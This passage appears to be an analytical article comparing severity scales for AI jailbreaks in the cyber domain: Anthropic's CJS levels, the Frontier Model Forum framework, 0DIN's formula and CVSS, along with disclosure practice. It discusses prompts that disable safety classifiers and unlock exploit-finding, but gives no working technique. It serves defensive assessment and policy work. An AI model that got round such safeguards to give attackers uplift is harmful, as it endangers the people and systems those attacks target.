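| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
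| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | A lot of work by someone skilled with language models | Little work, because the model does most of it |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A public technique, or one that is almost as easy to find |

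If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its breadth. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. A breadth score of zero doesn't stop the scoring, so a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still rate above CJS-0.

Anthropic considers two kinds of expertise separately. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows about cyberattacks, or only a novice. Ease of weaponization depends on how much the user has to know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces an expert-level exploit, but only after a day of work by a skilled prompter, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

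The breadth axis counts targets as well as tasks. A technique that finds the same type of flaw in thousands of programs is broader than one that finds a single flaw, even though both unlock only one type of task. The technique in Amazon's report would therefore score above zero for breadth, because it found several vulnerabilities. Its overall rating would still be CJS-0 if other public models could already do everything it unlocked, as Anthropic claims. The officials who thought it had unlocked dangerous capabilities would presumably give it a higher score for capability gain. Settling this disagreement would mainly require evidence about uplift, which the scale itself doesn't supply.

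Anthropic allows a scorer to raise the provisional level but never to lower it, and gives three examples of reasons to raise it. One is a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. Another is a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model. The third is a jailbreak that becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

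This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. But the developer can still influence the result through its choice of the four scores, especially the capability gain score, because a zero there overrides everything else. An outside reviewer who has time to check only one score should check capability gain.

The rule also allows a higher level for a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, but not a lower level for one that it can fix within hours. For example, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Such a prompt gets this level even though developers tend to block that kind first. The level describes how dangerous the prompt is while it works, so readers need separate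 information about how long it is likely to keep working.

At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces an ordinary tutorial example of SQL injection, a common attack on website databases. The jailbreak adds nothing because anyone can look up such an example.

### The Log4Shell examples

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rating depends on the date. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

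Anthropic scores three hypothetical examples in which someone jailbreaks a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. The first two take place in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. The third takes place today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, and the severity level falls only because attackers now have better tools.

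The 2021 examples also show why breadth cannot be decisive. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, but an attacker who alone knew of the flaw could have broken into servers all over the world. That finding would also fit Anthropic's description of an output dangerous enough to justify raising the level.

The third example is harder to apply to real reports. Testers like to use known flaws because they can easily check whether the model has found the right one. But a test that uses only flaws scanners already detect will always show a capability gain of zero. As with the flaws in Amazon's report, that result is convincing only if the tester has also tried the technique on harder problems. Testers could use flaws that experts have found but not yet published, which would keep the test difficult and still give them an answer to check against.

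### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari's Business Standard article *Explained* lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These correspond closely to Anthropic's axes. The first two describe how severe the capabilities unlocked by a jailbreak are, and the other two describe how likely attackers are to use the jailbreak. The Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December.

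According to Ferreira's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each factor gets a score from 0 to 3, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. A jailbreak with little capability gain therefore cannot reach the top of the scale even if it is broad, easy to use and public, and one with a large gain cannot drop to the bottom even if it is narrow or hard to find.

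In Anthropic's draft, a capability gain score of zero similarly overrides the other factors. Above zero, the draft adds the scores together, so breadth and the other factors can make up for a small gain. The Forum's ceiling limits how much they can compensate. Its floor also automatically sets a higher minimum for a narrow technique that produces something very dangerous, which covers some of what Anthropic leaves to the scorer's discretion.

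For this to work, scorers have to define capability gain the same way. Kumari describes it as the "new or restricted" capability that a jailbreak unlocks, but a restricted capability isn't always new to an attacker. For instance, Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit-writing even when a weaker model could write the same exploit. If scorers counted every restricted capability as a gain, they would be measuring how badly the safeguards failed rather than what the attacker gained. Ferreira describes a baseline that moves as other tools improve, which means scorers should count only what is new.

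### Two categories or most of a domain

Tom's Hardware reported that the Forum's top score for scope requires a jailbreak to work across at least two unrelated categories of attack. FAR.AI sets a much higher bar for a universal jailbreak, which must work on more than 75 per cent of the requests in one domain.

To see the difference, imagine a test with 100 blocked cyber tasks, ten in each of ten unrelated categories.

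| Hypothetical jailbreak | Breadth | More than 75% of the domain? | At least two unrelated categories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on all ten tasks in one category | 10% | No | No |
| Works on three tasks in each of two categories | 6% | No | Yes |
| Works on eight tasks in each of ten categories | 80% | Yes | Yes |

The second jailbreak gets the top score for scope even though it unlocks fewer tasks than the first. It also gets the same score as the third, which unlocks more than 13 times as many. In this test, any jailbreak that passes FAR.AI's cut-off must work in at least eight categories, so it would get the Forum's top score. But a jailbreak can get the top score without passing the cut-off, so someone who reads "maximum scope" as "universal" could greatly overestimate what it does. The score also depends on how many tasks a jailbreak must unlock in a category for that category to count.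 If one is enough, two lucky answers in different categories might earn the top score.

A low bar still has some advantages. A jailbreak that works on two unrelated kinds of attack is less likely to depend on a single gap in the classifier's training, so it is more likely to work on other kinds too. Testers can also check two categories in an afternoon, whereas a reliable estimate of breadth takes many more questions. A developer deciding which report to investigate first may find a quick warning more useful than a precise percentage a week later.

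The Forum's framework applies only to cyber jailbreaks. A technique that unlocked nearly every biological request but no cyber request would be universal by FAR.AI's rule but would have no rating on the Forum's scale.

### Three invented findings

The next table scores three invented jailbreaks on the Forum's four factors. The findings and scores are illustrations, and neither comes from the Forum.

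| Invented finding | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Simple total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, no uplift: a prompt on a public forum gets an old model to answer nearly every blocked cyber request, with nothing that free tools don't already offer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Narrow, high uplift: a specialist spends two months on a technique that makes a model find one type of browser flaw that no other tool can find | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
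| Broad, high uplift: a skilled tester gets a leading model to do expert-level work on several unrelated types of attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

If the scores were simply added, the harmless public prompt would tie with the most dangerous finding, and both would rank well above the browser technique. Capability gain changes this order by setting a ceiling and a floor on severity. The ceiling keeps the public prompt at the bottom, and the floor keeps the browser technique above it. The broad jailbreak of the leading model ranks highest because it combines high uplift with wide scope.

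On Anthropic's scale, the public prompt would get CJS-0 immediately. The browser technique would get points for capability gain and some for breadth, since it finds a type of flaw rather than a single flaw. A scorer could then raise the technique's level if it turned up a critical flaw in a popular browser.

The second and third findings both have the highest capability gain, but breadth still separates them. The third would help attackers with many different aims and would be harder for defenders to prepare for. Breadth therefore affects severity most among jailbreaks that already provide real uplift.

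The zero for the public prompt could also lead the developer to think nothing is wrong, although the safeguards have failed on almost every cyber request. If the developer put the same safeguards around a much stronger model and the prompt still worked, the score for capability gain could jump from 0 to 3. A developer planning its next release therefore needs to see the score for scope as well as the overall rating.

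0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach. 0DIN gives a jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

> score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects covered + 0.30 × fidelity)

Fidelity measures the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80 per cent, which gives a score of 6.95. The jailbreak's spread across vendors, models and subjects accounts for 70 per cent of the weight, and the score does not include uplift.

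If the public prompt worked with full fidelity on every vendor, model and subject in the test, it would score 10. If the browser technique affected one model from one of the five vendors and could not be adapted to other subjects, it would score 3.65 at full fidelity. 0DIN's formula is useful for finding out how many products share a weakness, but it does not measure how much harm the weakness might cause.

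### Comparison with CVSS

Both jailbreak scales draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber describes Anthropic's scale as explicitly modelled on it. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical. The score depends partly on how easily someone can exploit the flaw, such as whether they first need an account on the system, and partly on the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. A flaw that causes no such damage scores zero however easy it is to exploit, much as Anthropic's scoring ends when capability gain is zero.

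Unlike the CJS scale, CVSS doesn't subtract what attackers could already do, because it rates the flaw in the software rather than the help an attacker gets in finding or using it. Log4Shell had a CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still does, because an unpatched server is as vulnerable as ever. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell has meanwhile dropped to CJS-0.

Software flaws are also more stable than jailbreaks. A version of a program either has a flaw or doesn't, and anyone with a copy can check. A jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others, and it may stop working after an update to a classifier that outsiders cannot see. A jailbreak rating therefore needs to include the date, the exact system tested and the success rate, because nobody can check it later without them.

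Scorers disagree even when the flaws are stable and the scale is established. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares the severity ratings Claude Mythos Preview gave to 27 flaws it found in open-source software with the ratings after outside experts and the software's maintainers reviewed them.

| Rating | Given by Mythos | After outside review |
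|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Reviewers changed 14 of the 27 ratings, and in 13 of those cases Mythos had overstated the severity. For example, it rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos had read the source code, which didn't show how people run the program.

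People who score jailbreaks face a similar problem. From a transcript alone, they can see what the model wrote, but not whether monitoring would have caught the attacker or whether other tools would have given the same help. The sample is small and consists of software flaws rated by a model, so it can't show how often people would misjudge jailbreaks, but it suggests that someone with more context should review a finder's first rating.

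That reviewer may also have a stake in the score. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO itself settled on medium. MinIO had good reasons, since an attacker must already have a high-level credential and can only read data. But whoever finds a flaw often gains from a high rating, while the seller usually gains from a low one. Publishing the reasons for each score would help outsiders judge whether a reduction is justified or just suits the seller.

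The harm from a jailbreak also depends on where the model is used. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge a jailbreak incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone. The same prompt might only produce offensive text in a chatbot, but it could expose customer records if the model can search a company's database. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own systems. A company that uses AI agents would need to adjust a developer's jailbreak rating in a similar way, because the developer may not know what its customers have connected to the model.

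### When many vendors are affected

A jailbreak that works on many companies' models can still get a low severity rating. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on AI services from several major companies. CERT/CC called them low in severity on their own, although they could get the services to produce material on subjects such as weapons and malware.

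CERT/CC's judgement makes sense by the standards of conventional software security. The jailbreaks made a model produce output it shouldn't, but they did not break into the companies' servers or expose other users' data, so the usual measures of damage hardly apply. How much such output matters depends on what information the model can provide. But CERT/CC also recognised in its note that the risk was greater because so many services shared the weakness.

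A jailbreak that affects more vendors would score higher on 0DIN's formula. Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Forum's has an axis for this, since breadth and scope count targets, tasks and types of attack on a model. This keeps breadth separate from transferability, but it can hide a practical problem. A developer can fix a jailbreak alone if it works on only one model, but if it works on eight companies' models, attackers can keep using it until the slowest company responds.

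### Adding up unlike things

A common objection to such scales is that their scores are ordinal, which means they rank cases but don't measure how far apart they are. A capability gain of 2 is worse than a gain of 1, but not necessarily twice as bad, and a point for breadth isn't necessarily equal to a point for discoverability. Adding these scores can produce a total that looks more exact than it is.

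Anthropic says its levels are exponential, which offers a partial defence. If each score were the logarithm of some underlying quantity, adding the scores would be the same as multiplying the quantities:

> log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D* = log (*G* × *B* × *E* × *D*)

*G* is the harm that the jailbreak adds on one task, and *B* is the number of tasks. *E* reflects how many attackers could use the technique, and *D* reflects how many could obtain it. The product of these factors is a rough estimate of the total harm, so adding the scores would be reasonable. A score of zero would then mean multiplying the harm by one, so a capability gain of zero needs its own rule. Without that rule, a jailbreak that adds no harm could still get a high total from the other three factors.

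The defence works only if a point multiplies the harm by the same amount on every axis. Nobody has measured these multiples, but suppose each point of capability gain makes the harm ten times greater, while each point of breadth only doubles it. Two jailbreaks have the same scores for ease and discoverability. The first scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for breadth, and the second scores 1 and 3. Their totals are equal, but the first multiplies the harm by 2,000 and the second by 80, so the first is 25 times as serious.

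Developers now have few better options. Clymer and colleagues' method estimates expected harm directly, but its inputs are very uncertain. A scale with four scores is quick to use, and scorers who disagree can see which score they disagree about. The designers of CVSS faced the same objection and changed their method in version 4.0, where experts compared and ranked groups of similar flaws instead of relying on a formula alone. As it tests its framework, the Forum could also ask experts to rank real jailbreaks and check whether the scores put them in the same order.

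### Baselines that move

The moving baseline in the Log4Shell examples is deliberate, but it causes a problem when several companies reach the same capability at about the same time.

Suppose three companies release models that can find a kind of flaw no older tool could, and someone jailbreaks all three. If scorers count the other two jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools, each jailbreak adds nothing and gets CJS-0, even though the three together give attackers an ability nobody had a month earlier. The order of discovery would also matter, since if jailbreaks were scored as they were found, the first would get a high rating and the next two would get CJS-0.

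Scorers could leave other jailbroken models out of the baseline, which would give all three jailbreaks a high rating. But this would exaggerate the benefit of fixing only one jailbreak, because, as FAR.AI noted when it launched its leaderboard, an attacker refused by one model can move on to the next. A baseline that includes the other models suits a regulator considering whether to suspend one product, because the regulator needs to know what attackers could still get elsewhere. Leaving those models out makes more sense for an industry body deciding whether all its members should act, since it needs to know what attackers could do if every member fixed its model.

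### Cyber only, and written by developers

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, although developers' concern about universal jailbreaks began with biological and chemical weapons. Applying the scales to biology could give breadth too little weight, because a novice working on a weapon is likely to need help with more steps than someone who lacks only an exploit. Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition, since turning instructions into a weapon takes laboratory work as well as prompting.

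Anthropic also excludes fraud, scams and cryptocurrency theft from the scope of its cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of these. A jailbreak that helped criminals defraud thousands of people might therefore be serious but have no obvious place on the CJS scale.

Cyberattacks are a practical place to start because scorers can compare a jailbroken model with scanners and other public tools, and can test whether an exploit works by running it on an isolated computer. They can't safely test instructions for a biological weapon this way, so a score for capability gain in biology would depend much more on expert opinion.

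Developers have a conflict of interest when they rate jailbreaks of their own models, and the same conflict arises when they help write the severity scales. The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes work that draws on the member firms' expertise, along with advice from outside specialists.

The rules are mixed evidence of this. The low bar for maximum scope and Anthropic's ban on lowering a provisional level both tend to raise ratings, which a self-serving author wouldn't choose. But making capability gain decisive helps any company that can point to a rival's model with the same abilities, an argument Anthropic relied on in June. Outsiders could balance the developers' influence by checking the baseline and independently scoring a sample of the same jailbreaks.

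### Reporting a jailbreak

A severity scale affects regulators and can also determine how quickly a company responds to a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks lack a safe channel for reporting them, and that developers can dispute the severity of a finding and set their own deadlines for fixing it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he sees the problem from the researcher's side and has an interest in the outcome.

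Ordinary software has better-established customs for disclosing flaws. A researcher usually reports one privately, gives the company a fixed period to repair it, and then publishes the details. If the company won't respond, or if the flaw affects many companies, a body such as CERT/CC can coordinate. Publication puts pressure on slow companies and lets users protect themselves.

The customs for disclosing software flaws don't transfer easily to jailbreaks. Users who learn of a software flaw can install a patch, but they can't repair the classifiers on a company's servers. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it therefore helps attackers and gives ordinary users little they can act on. But if a researcher stays silent indefinitely, the developer has less reason to fix the jailbreak quickly.

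The discoverability axis makes this conflict sharper. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak gets a higher rating if a researcher publishes the technique than if they keep it confidential. This is accurate, since more attackers can use a public technique. But if a developer fixed jailbreaks strictly in order of their ratings, researchers who kept their techniques confidential might wait longest for a fix. The developer could avoid this by setting deadlines according to what the rating would be if the technique leaked.

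Discoverability also measures whether attackers could obtain a technique, which is different from whether they are using it. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive operations. Evidence of active use would be a good reason to raise a provisional level, and Anthropic's list of reasons allows it.

Developers have some channels of their own for reporting and sharing jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum says in its *Progress Update* that its members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another in confidence. This is especially useful for transferable jailbreaks, because a company can test its own models against a technique found on a rival's. But the arrangement is confidential and limited to members, so an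 outside researcher may never learn whether a report led to a fix, and has no neutral party to appeal to if the developer rates the jailbreak too low.
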